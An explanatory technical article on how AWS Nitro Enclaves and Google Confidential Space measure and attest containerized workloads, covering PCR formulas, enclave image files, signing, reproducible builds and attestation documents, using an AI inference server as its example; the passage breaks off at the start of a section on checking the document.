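# How AWS Nitro Enclaves and Google Confidential Space measure containerized workloads

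## What has to be measured when a container runs on someone else's machine?

AWS Nitro Enclaves and Google Confidential Space are cloud services that run a program in isolation and produce signed evidence of which program it is. The evidence serves somebody elsewhere: a hospital about to send patient records, say, or a company about to release the key to its AI model. That party cannot inspect the machine. It can check a signature, compare some hashes with the ones it expects, and then decide whether to hand over the secret. (A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. Change one bit of the data and the fingerprint comes out completely different.)

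Both services start from a container image, the standard package for server software. Nitro Enclaves, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), splits an isolated virtual machine, the enclave, off from a virtual machine that the customer already rents, the parent instance. According to AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?*, an enclave has no persistent storage, no external network and no way to log in, and even the parent instance's administrator cannot access the data inside. Amazon announced the feature in December 2019, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS announces general availability of secure computing EC2 Nitro Enclaves* (2020), and opened it to all customers on 28 October 2020 (AWS, 2020). Google announced Confidential Space in October 2022. It runs the container on a hardened operating system that Google supplies, inside a virtual machine with hardware isolation, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential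 Space overview*.

### What a container image contains

A container image contains a program and the files and libraries it needs. The Open Container Initiative, an industry body, defines the format in its *OCI Image Spec*. An image for one type of processor consists of layers, a configuration and a manifest.

Each layer is an archive of files to add, change or delete relative to the layer beneath it. Stacked in order, the layers make up the program's file system. The configuration is a small text file of settings. Its entrypoint specifies the program to start, its command supplies default arguments for that program, and its environment variables are named values that the program can read while it runs. Labels are free-form notes, which an author can use in Confidential Space to limit what the operator may change. The manifest lists the digests of the configuration and every layer.

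A digest is the name of a hash function followed by the hash of some content. For content C and the usual function, SHA-256, it is

digest(C) = "sha256:" + hex(SHA-256(C))

where hex() writes the hash as 64 hexadecimal characters. Because the manifest contains the digests of the other parts, a change to one character of one file alters the digest of its layer, which alters the manifest, which alters the manifest's own digest. That last value is the image digest, and it fixes the whole image. Anyone who downloads the image from a server they do not trust can recompute the digests and see whether the content matches.

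Two similar-looking values are easy to confuse with the image digest, and a verifier who compares the digest with either of them will reject the correct image. The first is the image ID, which the Open Container Initiative's *OCI Image Configuration* defines as the hash of the configuration file alone. The second exists when an author publishes versions for several types of processor, and is the digest of the index that lists their manifests.

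People usually refer to an image by a tag, such as `inference-server:v1`. A tag is a human-readable pointer kept by the registry, the server that stores the images, and anyone who controls the registry can later point it at a different image. *Images*, a page in the documentation for the container management system Kubernetes, warns that a moved tag can leave some machines running the old code and others the new. A digest is computed from the image's content with SHA-256, so it can't refer to different content unless someone finds two inputs with the same hash. A remote party therefore learns very little from evidence that names only a tag.

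### One inference server

Suppose an author publishes an image of an inference server, a program that answers requests using a trained AI model. The entrypoint is `/app/serve`, the command is `--model=model-a`, and one environment variable, `LOG_PROMPTS=0`, keeps users' prompts out of the logs. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are either stored in an image layer or downloaded when the server starts. A user with confidential prompts knows the image digest and wants to be sure that the prompts will go to this server, running with these settings.

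The image digest covers the entrypoint, command and environment variable that the author wrote, but under the specification these are only defaults. Whoever starts the container may replace the entrypoint and the command, and may add, change or remove environment variables. The Open Container Initiative does not restrict these changes. An operator could therefore start the server with `LOG_PROMPTS=1` or `--model=model-b`, or replace the entrypoint with a command shell included in the image, without changing the image digest.

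Downloaded weights leave a similar gap. The digest covers the code that fetches them but not the weights themselves, unless that code checks the download against a hash stored inside the image.

The operating system also has to be measured, because a container shares its kernel, the core of that system, with whatever else runs on the machine. A tampered-with kernel could copy the prompts out of memory while the container ran exactly as the author intended. A complete measurement of this server therefore covers its files, the settings in force when it started, the operating system below it, and the weights, however they were loaded.

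### Isolation and evidence

Isolation comes from a trusted execution environment. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by an industry group called the Confidential Computing Consortium, defines this as an environment that gives some level of assurance that unauthorized parties cannot view the data in use inside it, alter that data, or alter the code. The unauthorized parties can include other programs on the host, the host's operating system and hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into virtual ones), system administrators, service providers and the owner of the hardware. The consortium excludes attacks on availability, so the host can always switch the workload off. It also excludes physical attacks that need long or invasive access to the chip, and assumes that there is no exploitable side channel, such as a pattern of power use or timing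 that lets an observer work out a secret.

None of the three properties ensures that the right code is running. Code integrity means that outsiders cannot alter the running code, but a trusted execution environment protects a server that logs every prompt just as well as one that logs none. Isolation therefore needs attestation, the process by which a running workload proves its measurements to a remote party with a signature. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of software or settings, recorded where the measured software cannot later rewrite it.

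The place of recording is usually a platform configuration register, or PCR. The name comes from the trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that cloud providers also offer in virtual form. Nitro uses the same name for its own registers, though it numbers and fills them differently. In a TPM, software cannot simply write a value of its choice into a register that holds boot measurements. It can only extend the register, an operation that the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) defines as hashing the old value together with the new data:

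new = H(old | digest)

Here H is the hash function and the bar joins two strings. Suppose a register starts at R₀, a string of zeros, and the machine loads a bootloader with digest a and then a kernel with digest b. The register becomes R₁ = H(R₀ | a) and then R₂ = H(R₁ | b). Loading the same two items in the opposite order gives a different result. A malicious kernel can extend the register further once it is running, but it cannot get back to the value an unmodified kernel would have left. To do that, it would have to find an input that hashes to a chosen output, which nobody knows how to do for SHA-256.

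One register can record any number of items this way, but nobody can recover the items from its final value. The machine therefore keeps an event log, which lists what it measured and in what order. The verifier repeats the extend operations from the log and compares the result with the signed register. The log needs no protection, since an edited log would give a result that doesn't match the register.

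A restart clears the registers, so modified firmware (the first code a machine runs) could replay a list of good measurements if it survived the restart. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview*, this attack fails because only a restart of the virtual machine resets its virtual TPM, and the hypervisor loads a clean copy of the firmware on every restart.

### Before launch, or while the software loads

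The simplest approach, which Nitro Enclaves takes, is to put everything into one file and hash it before anything runs. Its tools convert the container image into an enclave image file, which, according to AWS's *Nitro Enclaves concepts*, includes a Linux operating system, libraries and the applications. The build command prints the values of PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2, which cover the whole file and its main parts, as AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* shows with a sample program. The author therefore knows the expected values before any enclave exists, and the verifier has only a few fixed values to compare. The drawback is that if the inference server's model flag is part of the file, changing it means building a new file, publishing new values and updating every verifier.

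Confidential Space measures in stages. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force reference document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, illustrates the general pattern with a device that has startup code in read-only memory, a bootloader and a kernel. The startup code measures the bootloader and then starts it, and the bootloader does the same for the kernel. Because each stage measures the next before handing over control, no stage reports on itself. Confidential Space extends this chain to a program called the launcher, which downloads the container and measures it along with its settings. This lets one Google operating system serve every customer, and lets an operator choose settings at startup while keeping a record of the choice.

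A staged chain can fail in more places. As Birkholz and colleagues point out, a TPM records only the measurements that other software sends it. If a stage reads a configuration file without measuring it, the final register value still looks correct, and the verifier learns nothing about the file. An attacker who controls the disk might also swap a program after a stage measures it but before it runs. Google Cloud says that its own security review found neither kind of flaw in the early boot components. A verifier who relies on the chain therefore also relies on the provider's report on its own system.

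Neither Nitro's file hash nor Google's chain covers what the inference server itself downloads once it is running, including model weights.

### Four parties, two of them adversaries of different kinds

The workload author builds the container image. The operator is the cloud customer whose account runs it. The cloud provider, AWS or Google, owns the hardware and runs the hypervisor. The verifier checks the evidence and decides whether to release keys or data. Birkholz and colleagues split this last role between a verifier that judges the evidence and a relying party that acts on the judgement, but "verifier" covers both here until they need to be distinguished. In one of their examples, which is similar to the inference server, the owner of a machine learning model releases the model, or the key to decrypt it, only after the device that will run it passes attestation.

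One company may fill several roles. A firm that writes an inference server and runs it in its own cloud account is both author and operator. Its users still need evidence of which image is running, because the firm could publish one image and run another.

Most of what matters in comparing these systems depends on distinguishing the operator from the provider, though people often call both "the host". The operator has power over the account. In Google's description, operators typically have full administrative control of the project in which the workload runs. They can change the contents of disks, intercept network connections, set the values from which the launcher reads its configuration, and starve the machine of memory to try to trigger a badly tested error. Measurement works well against much of this. If the operator starts the server with `LOG_PROMPTS=1` and the evidence includes the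 environment variable, the verifier detects the change and withholds the key.

The provider controls the component that produces the evidence. AWS designed the Nitro Hypervisor, which isolates the enclave and issues the signed attestation document, and the signature chains to AWS's own root certificate. The document is in effect AWS's statement about what one of its customers is running. AWS similarly describes enclaves on its confidential computing page as a way for customers to protect data "from their own users and applications".

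Google Cloud describes the workload author, the operator and the data owners as parties who need not trust one another, but it does not include itself among them. Its threat model excludes attacks on Google Cloud itself, such as an escape from one virtual machine into the host. Memory encryption in the processor limits what Google could read, but Google supplies the firmware and the virtual TPM that signs the measurements.

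So a system can exclude the operator almost completely and still require the verifier to trust the provider. Comparing hashes more carefully would not remove that requirement, because someone who had compromised the hypervisor or the signing key could supply the hashes the verifier expects. Protection against the provider has to rely on something the provider does not control, such as a key that the chip manufacturer put in the processor.

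This leaves two questions about the inference server. Does each service let a verifier write a check that passes only for this image with `--model=model-a`, `LOG_PROMPTS=0` and the intended weights? When that check passes, what can the operator and the provider each still do? The same questions apply to Confidential Containers built on Kata, an open-source alternative in which an agent inside the virtual machine accepts or refuses the host's requests according to a policy.

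## What do PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2 of a Nitro enclave cover?

PCR0 covers everything a Nitro enclave boots from its image file: the kernel, its boot options, and the archives that contain the rest of the operating system and the application. PCR1 covers the kernel, the boot options and the startup files. PCR2 covers the application. The container's start command and environment variables are in the same archive as the application. Changing `LOG_PROMPTS=0` to `LOG_PROMPTS=1` therefore changes both PCR0 and PCR2, which lets a verifier detect a change it could not detect from the image digest alone.

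### From container image to enclave image file

The command `nitro-cli build-enclave` does the conversion. It accepts either a finished container image or a directory with a Dockerfile, which contains the instructions Docker follows to build an image. According to AWS's *nitro-cli build-enclave*, the command runs on any Linux machine, including those outside AWS. A user who doubts the author's published values can therefore repeat the conversion on their own computer.

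The container image has no kernel, so AWS supplies a compiled one, along with a few other files that the author installs with the tools. Researchers traced where each part comes from in Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves*, which the security firm published in February 2024. The supplied files are:

- the kernel, which in May 2024 was still a version of Linux 4.14 that Amazon maintains, according to AWS;
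- the kernel's command line, a string of options that the kernel reads as it boots;
- `init`, the first program that the kernel starts;
- the driver for the Nitro Secure Module (NSM), the device through which an enclave asks the hypervisor for an attestation document;
- `linuxkit`, a program that unpacks container images on the build machine and does not itself go into the enclave.

The build then runs as follows.

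1. `nitro-cli` finds the container image. Given a Dockerfile, it builds the image. Given a name, it uses a local copy if the machine has one, and otherwise downloads the image from a registry.
2. `linuxkit` extracts the image's files and packs them into an archive under the directory `rootfs/`. Next to them go two small files: `.cmd`, with the start command, and `.env`, with the environment variables. This archive is the application ramdisk.
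3. `linuxkit` packs `init` and the NSM driver into another archive, the boot ramdisk.
4. `nitro-cli` writes the kernel, the command line, both ramdisks and some information about the build into one enclave image file (EIF), and prints PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2.

A ramdisk is an archive that the kernel unpacks into memory and uses in place of a disk. The enclave has no disk, so the whole file system must fit in memory. In November 2020 AWS added a rule that an enclave's memory must be at least four times the size of its EIF, according to AWS's *Releases*. Under that rule, an enclave with 10 GB of model weights in its image would need more than 40 GB of memory.

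The build can go wrong at step 1 if the build machine already has an image named `inference-server:v1`, because the tool packs that image, which may be old, without contacting the registry. Docker keeps no record of where an image came from, so Trail of Bits recommends checking the build logs.

When the operator launches the enclave, the parent instance gives up some memory and processors, copies the EIF into that memory and has the Nitro Hypervisor start the enclave. The hypervisor places the kernel and ramdisks in memory itself, without a bootloader. The kernel starts `init`, which loads the NSM driver, makes `rootfs/` the root of the file system, and runs the command from `.cmd` with the variables from `.env`.

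The start command and environment therefore come from the measured file, so the operator cannot switch to `--model=model-b` without changing PCR0 and PCR2. The operator could still influence a server that fetches its settings from outside the enclave. For example, if `/app/serve` read its prompt-logging setting from the parent instance over the enclave's local socket, the registers would cover the code that reads the setting but not the value it receives.

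The example server also needs a small change before it will run this way. According to AWS's *Enclave Image File (EIF) Specification* (2024), the command file contains the Dockerfile's CMD, or its ENTRYPOINT if there is no CMD. The inference server has both, so on a literal reading `.cmd` would contain only `--model=model-a`. That isn't a program, so the server would not start. Putting the whole line, `/app/serve --model=model-a`, into CMD would fix this.

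### The formulas

An EIF consists of a 548-byte header followed by up to 32 sections. Each section has a short header of its own, with its type and size, and then its data. Trail of Bits reconstructed how the section data becomes three register values:

PCR0 = SHA384(0⁴⁸ | SHA384(kernel | cmdline | ramdisk₁ | ramdisk₂ | …))

PCR1 = SHA384(0⁴⁸ | SHA384(kernel | cmdline | ramdisk₁))

PCR2 = SHA384(0⁴⁸ | SHA384(ramdisk₂ | ramdisk₃ | …))

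Here ramdisk₁ is the boot ramdisk and ramdisk₂ is the application ramdisk. An EIF may contain more ramdisks, which count as part of the application. SHA-384 is a hash function from the same family as SHA-256, with a 48-byte output, and 0⁴⁸ is 48 zero bytes.

The outer hash is the extend operation of a TPM, applied once to a register that starts at zero. QEMU, an open-source program that emulates computers and can boot EIFs, follows the same steps. In *AWS nitro-enclave machine* (Chowdhury, 2024), the emulator sets every register to zero, extends PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2 once each, and then locks the first 16 registers so that software in the enclave cannot extend them further. A Nitro verifier needs no event log because each of the three registers is extended only once, with a file that the enclave's author can publish.

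The Nitro Hypervisor's code is closed, so nobody outside AWS can read the formulas there, but the other evidence agrees with them. In June 2024, four months after Trail of Bits complained that no specification of the format existed, AWS published one that describes the same calculation. It also states that the sections are hashed in the order they appear in the file. The parser in *EIF (Enclave Image Format) related helpers* (Chowdhury, 2024) computes three hashes over the same sections.

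QEMU's agreement is limited evidence because its code probably repeats what AWS had published. An Amazon engineer, Alexander Graf, reviewed the code, but the commit message by Chowdhury (2024), in *hw/core*, links to AWS's public repository for the format. A worked example in AWS's *Establishing verifiable security*, from August 2025, is better evidence about the real hypervisor. In that example, the build tool prints a PCR0 that begins `fac540c3`, and after launch the list of running enclaves, which takes its measurements from the hypervisor, shows the same value.

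QEMU also departs from the formulas when a developer passes it extra kernel options. It appends them to the EIF's command line after computing the hashes, so the emulated enclave boots with options that its PCR values do not cover.

### "Without the section data"

PCR0 is a hash that includes the data of each measured section of the image file (the kernel, the command line and the ramdisks) and excludes the headers. AWS's specification states this correctly, but its table of registers describes PCR0 as a measure of the contents of the image file "without the section data", which would leave only headers. The phrase was probably meant to be "without the section headers". The same table describes PCR1 as covering the kernel and boot ramdisk but omits the command line, which PCR1 also covers.

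| Part of the EIF | PCR0 | PCR1 | PCR2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | yes | yes | no |
| Kernel command line | yes | yes | no |
| Boot ramdisk (`init`, NSM driver) | yes | yes | no |
| Application ramdisk (`rootfs/`, `.cmd`, `.env`) | yes | no | yes |
| File header and section headers | no | no | no |
| Metadata | no | no | no |
| Signature | no | no | no |

Running an ordinary SHA-384 tool on the whole EIF does not produce PCR0, because the tool also hashes the headers and metadata and skips the outer step. Signing an EIF does not change PCR0, PCR1 or PCR2. AWS shows the registers of a sample program with and without a signature, and these three values are identical. They have to be, because the signature is over PCR0. PCR8 covers the signing certificate.

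If the operator starts the enclave in debug mode, which lets the parent instance read the enclave's console, every register in the attestation document is zero. A verifier that compares the registers with published values therefore rejects the enclave.

### Moving bytes across a boundary

The formulas concatenate the sections without domain separation, so nothing marks where one section ends and the next begins. An attacker can therefore create two different files with the same hash without breaking SHA-384.

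Suppose the kernel is the single letter K, the command line is L, the boot ramdisk is AB and the application ramdisk is CD. An attacker moves C into the boot ramdisk and corrects the sizes in the headers, which no register covers.

| | Original file | Altered file |
|---|---|---|
| Boot ramdisk | AB | ABC |
| Application ramdisk | CD | D |
| Input to PCR0 | KLABCD | KLABCD |
| Input to PCR1 | KLAB | KLABC |
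| Input to PCR2 | CD | D |

PCR0 stays the same, while PCR1 and PCR2 both change. The file's CRC32 checksum catches accidental damage but does not protect against deliberate edits, because anyone who edits the file can recompute it.

Trail of Bits called this a "ticking pipe bomb" but judged that attackers could not exploit it at the time. The firm did not say why, but the likely reason is that the hypervisor joins all the ramdisks end to end in memory and the kernel reads them as one archive. In the toy example, the kernel reads ABCD either way, so the enclave runs the same software even though the two files differ on disk.

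That depends on how the hypervisor loads ramdisks today. If AWS later gave the boot ramdisk a privilege that the application ramdisk lacked, the position of the boundary would matter, and a verifier that checked only PCR0 would not detect a change in it. Trail of Bits therefore recommends checking PCR1 and PCR2 as well. When the sections are in their usual order, those two registers cover everything that PCR0 covers, plus the boundary between the two ramdisks. PCR0 adds a check on the order itself, and comparing a third value takes almost no extra work.

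Even checking all three registers does not protect every boundary. The kernel, the command line and the boot ramdisk are adjacent in the input to both PCR0 and PCR1. An attacker can therefore move the last byte of the kernel to the front of the command line, or the last byte of the command line to the front of the boot ramdisk, without changing the input to any of the three registers. Here the change does affect what runs, because the hypervisor has to treat a kernel and a command line differently.

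It is still hard to see how an attacker could exploit this, because they can't add or change bytes and can only split the same string in different places. Cutting the command line short would remove its last options, but the leftover text would sit at the start of the boot ramdisk, where the kernel expects an archive. The enclave would most likely fail to boot. This argument is based on the format, and nobody has proved it.

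AWS could remove the problem by hashing each section separately and then hashing the list of results, but the 2024 specification keeps the plain concatenation. A new formula would change the PCR values of every existing enclave, and customers have written those values into the policies that control access to their keys.

Checking only one of the narrower registers gives a verifier much weaker assurance. A verifier that checks only PCR2 would accept the correct inference server even on a kernel that copies prompts to the parent instance, and one that checks only PCR1 would accept any application.

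### Metadata and the missing image digest

The current EIF format requires a metadata section. It contains the image's name and version, the build time, the build tool and operating system, and Docker's description of the original container image. The image's author can add other fields. Trail of Bits found, and AWS confirms, that no PCR covers this section and that the hypervisor checks only that it exists.

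AWS leaves the metadata section out of the measurements by design and has not changed this. If PCR0 covered the build time, no two builds would have the same PCR0. The risk is that people will trust the metadata. `nitro-cli` displays the section on request, and an operator could edit it to give a prompt-logging server the name, version and Docker details of the approved one. The PCRs would still differ, but someone who checked only the name would not notice. Trail of Bits found it hard to imagine an exploit, but advises against letting a system's security depend on anything in the section.

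The Docker details in the metadata are also the closest an EIF comes to recording which container image it came from. The user in the example knows the server's image digest, but no Nitro register contains that digest, so they cannot compare it with anything in the signed evidence. PCR2 covers the files that `linuxkit` extracted, together with the command and the environment, so reorganising the same files into different layers would change the digest without changing any file that goes into the enclave. To get from a digest to a PCR value, the user has to download the image by its digest, convert it with the same version of the tools, and read the value they print.

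### AWS's precompiled files

Everyone who uses the same release of the tools gets the same kernel, `init` and NSM driver from the conversion, but this doesn't show what those files contain. `init` runs inside the enclave before the application, and a malicious version could read every prompt. Checking PCR1 would detect an `init` swapped after the author published the expected values, but not a malicious one already present when the author ran the build, because the author would have computed the published values from that file.

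The remedy is to compile the files from source and compare them. Trail of Bits tried this for version 1.2.2 of the tools, with three sets of files: those installed on an AWS machine, those in AWS's public `nitro-cli` repository, and those the researchers compiled from the published source. The two AWS kernels were identical, but the researchers' kernel differed, probably because of different configuration settings. For `init` and the NSM driver, all three copies had different hashes.

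Compilers produce different output for many innocent reasons, so a mismatch of this kind is not a sign of tampering. But it meant that nobody could confirm that the programs inside an enclave came from the published source without reverse-engineering the compiled files. Trail of Bits saw two choices, to reverse-engineer them or to trust AWS. Anyone who accepts Nitro evidence already trusts AWS, which signs it. But other parties handle the files before they reach the build machine, and the mismatch made it impossible to check whether the files had been replaced along the way.

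When Trail of Bits looked, the public source built the kernel, `init` and the driver, but not AWS's modified version of `linuxkit`. AWS now publishes instructions for building all four with either Docker or Nix, a build system that gives each program an exact list of inputs. In release 1.3.2 of the tools, AWS also replaced the outdated `linuxkit` 0.8 that Trail of Bits had criticised with one based on version 1.2.0. However, AWS does not promise in its instructions that the result will match the files it distributes. Turnkey, a company that runs its own service in Nitro enclaves, complains that Amazon supplies no signed, reproducible or even recent kernel for them. Turnkey builds its own with StageX, a set of tools for compiling software reproducibly from a few hundred bytes of starting code.

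### Two programs that read the same file differently

`nitro-cli describe-eif` prints the PCR values of an EIF without starting it. The hypervisor reads the file with its own private code. Trail of Bits tested how that code behaves by altering valid EIFs and trying to boot them.

The hypervisor accepted some damaged archives and unlisted data between sections. It used the header to find the number of sections and the position of each, and ignored anything beyond that number. `describe-eif` ignored both the number and the positions, so the two programs could read different sections from the same file and compute different PCR values. For example, if an attacker added a section that the header did not count, `describe-eif` would hash it but the hypervisor would skip it.

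This could fool someone who runs `describe-eif` on a stranger's EIF, sees the approved values, and trusts the enclave without asking for attestation. It does not fool a verifier who checks the signed attestation document, because the hypervisor supplies the values in it. Trail of Bits advises people to build the EIF themselves, or to start it and run `nitro-cli describe-enclaves`, which gets the values from the hypervisor.

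Whether AWS has fixed `describe-eif` is unclear. The release notes for `nitro-cli` up to version 1.3.1 list no fix, but since version 1.2.1 the tool has used a separate library for the format, which could contain one. The advice is easy to follow in either case. QEMU's parser is no substitute for the hypervisor's. Chowdhury made it follow the header's section count and positions, as the hypervisor does, but its checksum skips data between sections, which the hypervisor's includes. An EIF with such data can boot on AWS and fail in QEMU.

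### Why two builds of one Dockerfile can differ

So far the user has had to trust someone else for the expected PCR values. They could instead build the EIF from the server's source code and compare the three values with those in the attestation document. If the values match, the enclave is running that source code with those settings. This only works if building the same source always produces the same values, which isn't the case for most container images.

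*It's Not Just Timestamps* (Solarin, 2026) measured how often rebuilding a container image gives an identical result, using 2,000 GitHub repositories that contained a Dockerfile. Only 56% of the repositories produced an image, and 2.7% of those images were identical when rebuilt without special configuration. Changes to the build infrastructure raised that share by 18.6 percentage points, leaving 78.7% that still could not be reproduced. These figures may overstate the problem for PCR values, because a container image includes items, such as its creation date, that never reach a measured part of the EIF.

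The differences have ordinary causes. A Dockerfile that installs the latest version of a package may get a newer one next month. Compilers write dates and folder names into their output, and archive tools store files in varying order. Some build scripts also give temporary folders random names, as a developer points out on DEV Community. Comparing two hashes doesn't show whether they differ for one of these reasons or because someone added malicious code.

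Different versions of the Nitro tools can also produce different PCR values from an identical container image. According to AWS, release 1.3.1 came with a new `init`. If an author built the EIF with 1.3.0 and a user rebuilt it with 1.3.1, they would see different values in PCR0 and PCR1, although neither had changed the server. PCR2 would be the same if nothing else had changed, so publishing all three values helps users tell whether to look for the difference in AWS's files or in the application. The values also depend on the type of processor, because an EIF for ARM processors has a different kernel from one for Intel and AMD.

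The remedy is to fix every input. In its example of August 2025, AWS does this for a cryptography library from the company Fireblocks:

- The Dockerfile specifies its base image by digest, not by tag, and gives an exact version for each of the five packages that it installs.
- Kaniko, a tool that builds container images, sets the timestamps in the image to zero. Other tools do something similar through `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, an environment variable that supplies one fixed date for the whole build.
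- The conversion to an EIF happens inside an Amazon Linux container, also specified by digest, with version 1.4.2 of `nitro-cli`.

AWS prints the resulting image ID and all three PCR values so that readers can compare them with their own. Monzo's *Securing our software supply-chain better with reproducible builds for enclaves* describes much the same practice for the bank's enclaves, with base images pinned by hash and a fixed version of `nitro-cli`.

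AWS's recipe still doesn't fix every input. It downloads the current code from the Fireblocks repository without specifying a revision, so a reader who follows it after Fireblocks has changed the code will get different values. It also fixes the versions of the five packages but not of their dependencies, which include the compiler. To make the inference server's values reproducible a year later, its author would have to fix the source revision and the version of every package, and keep copies of them all in case the original servers delete old versions.

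Turnkey's EIFs are identical byte for byte, whoever builds them, and the company points out that AWS's tools don't provide this. AWS's example produces identical PCR values, which are enough for a verifier, but the EIFs' metadata can differ, including the build time. More importantly, Turnkey compiles the kernel from source, so a match ties both the kernel and the application to their source. In AWS's example, everyone inserts the same precompiled kernel and `init`, so a match ties the application to its source but only shows that the boot files are the ones AWS distributed.

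Many authors will not get this far, but a user can still check the second half of the build, which converts a finished image into an EIF. This step is more predictable than the unreliable step of building the image from a Dockerfile, since `linuxkit` tries to make identical copies of the files. A user who trusts the published image can convert it with the author's version of `nitro-cli` and expect matching PCR values. A match confirms that the enclave runs the published image, but not that the image was built from the published source.

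Others have proposed certifying the build instead of repeating it. The developer on DEV Community has GitHub's servers build the EIF in public view and uses Sigstore, a signing service for software, so that users can see which source the file came from, though they have to trust GitHub. *Attestable builds* (2025) goes further and runs the compiler inside a trusted execution environment, which can be a Nitro enclave, so that attestation covers the build as well. The paper argues against relying on reproducible builds alone because they protect users only if independent people keep rebuilding the software and comparing the results.

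## What do the other Nitro registers and the signed document add?

PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2 identify the software in an enclave. PCR3 identifies the parent instance's access role, PCR4 identifies the parent instance itself, and PCR8 identifies the certificate the publisher used to sign the image file. The verifier receives all six values in an attestation document signed by AWS. The document can also contain a public key, which the verifier can use to encrypt a secret that only this enclave can read.

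### PCR3 and PCR4: where the enclave runs

A machine on AWS gets its permissions from a role in Identity and Access Management (IAM), AWS's access control system. Each role has a full name, its Amazon Resource Name (ARN), which includes the number of the account that owns it. When an enclave launches, the hypervisor hashes the ARN of the parent's role into PCR3 and the parent's instance ID into PCR4:

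PCR3 = SHA384(0⁴⁸ | role ARN)

PCR4 = SHA384(0⁴⁸ | instance ID)

AWS gives a worked example of each. For the role `arn:aws:iam::123456789012:role/Webserver`, the input is 48 zero bytes followed by the 40 characters of the ARN, and the result begins `78fce75d` and ends `2e6921e6`. The instance ID `i-1234567890abcdef0` gives a value that begins `08f996b5`. Unlike PCR0, these two registers have no inner hash, so a verifier who hashes the ARN before extending the register will get a value that doesn't match. QEMU also extends both registers with the raw strings.

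Neither value depends on the software, so a server that logs every prompt still has the right PCR3 and PCR4 if it runs on the right machine. PCR3 can keep outsiders away from a key. Someone who obtains a copy of the EIF could run it in their own AWS account and request the key from there. Trail of Bits points out that side-channel attacks might be easier in that setting. However, PCR3 would not match, because the ARN of their role would contain a different account number. PCR3 restricts the operator less, because an operator with full control of the approved role's account can attach that role to any instance in it.

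A verifier that checks PCR4 accepts enclaves on only one parent machine. The PCR4 value doesn't exist until the operator launches that machine, and replacing the machine means updating every verifier.

### PCR8: who signed the image

Signing an EIF is optional. The author creates a private key and a certificate with the matching public key, and the tools add both the certificate and a signature to the file. Because the signature is over PCR0, the hypervisor can reject an image that someone changed after signing. PCR8 then records the certificate in its binary form:

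PCR8 = SHA384(0⁴⁸ | SHA384(certificate))

An EIF can contain several signatures, but Trail of Bits found that the hypervisor checks only the first. AWS's *nitro-cli pcr* describes a command that lets anyone with the certificate compute the expected PCR8 without the image.

AWS recommends checking PCR3 and PCR8 together because the check keeps working when the author changes the image or the operator replaces the machine. Trail of Bits prefers PCR0, backed up by PCR1 and PCR2, and offers PCR8 as an alternative. It sees one security benefit in PCR8, which is that nobody has to edit the key's access policy at each release, so the key's owner can let far fewer people edit it.

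The drawback is that many programs can share the same PCR8 value. Suppose build 1 of the inference server leaks prompts in its error messages, and the author fixes this in build 2. A verifier that checks PCR0 can reject build 1 by replacing its expected value with build 2's. A verifier that checks only PCR3 and PCR8 accepts both builds, so the operator can keep running build 1 or return to it later (a rollback attack). This verifier would also accept a test build with `LOG_PROMPTS=1` if the author had ever signed one with the same certificate.

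So a check on PCR0 accepts only one build, while a check on PCR8 accepts any build the key's holder has signed or will sign. Checking PCR8 can suit a company that writes its own enclaves and protects its own data, but not the user in the example, who wants one server with particular settings. If the firm that wrote the server also operates it, PCR8 gives that user almost no protection, because the firm can sign a different server at any time.

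Certificate expiry partly limits rollback. According to AWS, `nitro-cli run-enclave` fails if the certificate is no longer valid, and the certificate in AWS's example might last only 20 days. But PCR8 is a hash of the whole certificate, so renewing the certificate changes PCR8 even if the author keeps the same key. Short-lived certificates therefore require the frequent updates that PCR8 was meant to avoid. AWS documents the failure as an error in a command the operator runs, so a verifier can rely on expiry only if the hypervisor also enforces the date. Checking PCR0 alongside PCR8 is safer.

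Signing also doesn't detect moved section boundaries. Moving bytes from one ramdisk to the next leaves PCR0 unchanged, so the signature remains valid and PCR8 stays the same.

All of this depends on keeping the signing key safe. In February 2024, Trail of Bits criticised AWS's official procedure, which required developers to run `nitro-cli` on an AWS machine and copy the private key there. AWS's instructions did not tell them to protect the key with a passphrase. The firm recommended signing on an offline computer.

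AWS now has a separate signing command, described in its *nitro-cli sign-eif*. The command accepts either a local key file or a key in the Key Management Service (KMS), which stores cryptographic keys and performs operations with them. A signing key in KMS never leaves the service, so there is no file to steal. But anyone with permission to use the key can have KMS sign a program of their choice, so that permission must be guarded as carefully as a key file. The command also replaces any signature already in the EIF. An operator could therefore put their own certificate on the author's image, which would change only PCR8.

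### Requesting the attestation document

Only software inside the enclave can request an attestation document. It opens `/dev/nsm`, the device file for the Nitro Secure Module, and sends a request that can include a nonce (a random value chosen by the verifier), a public key and user data. The hypervisor adds the other fields and signs the result.

AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* defines nine fields:

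| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `module_id` | Identifier of the module that issued the document |
| `timestamp` | Time of creation, in milliseconds since the start of 1970 |
| `digest` | Hash function behind the register values, always SHA-384 |
| `pcrs` | Number and value of every locked register |
| `certificate` | Certificate for the key that signed the document |
| `cabundle` | Certificates that link that one to AWS's root certificate |
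| `public_key` | Optional key from the enclave |
| `user_data` | Optional data from the enclave |
| `nonce` | Optional nonce from the verifier |

The definition allows up to 1,024 bytes for each optional field. In a more detailed guide, copied in Rust Digger's *Nitro Enclaves Attestation Process*, AWS gives the same definition but tells verifiers to reject a nonce or user data above 512 bytes. Keeping each of these to 512 bytes or less satisfies both rules.

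A user of the inference server could start by sending it a nonce. The server then generates a key pair and requests a document containing the nonce and the public key. The user checks the document and encrypts the prompt with that key. The nonce shows that the document is new. The public key matters because the parent instance carries all of the enclave's traffic. Without a key in the document, the parent could pass the user a genuine document from the enclave and then read the prompts.

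User data can tie a document to one purpose. For example, it could contain a hash of the request that the document accompanies, so that nobody can attach the document to a different request.

The hypervisor signs these three fields without verifying them. They are only as reliable as the program that supplied them, so the verifier has to check the PCRs before using the fields. Trail of Bits also recommends that enclaves enforce a minimum nonce length and that users check the timestamp as well as the nonce.

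### Checking the document

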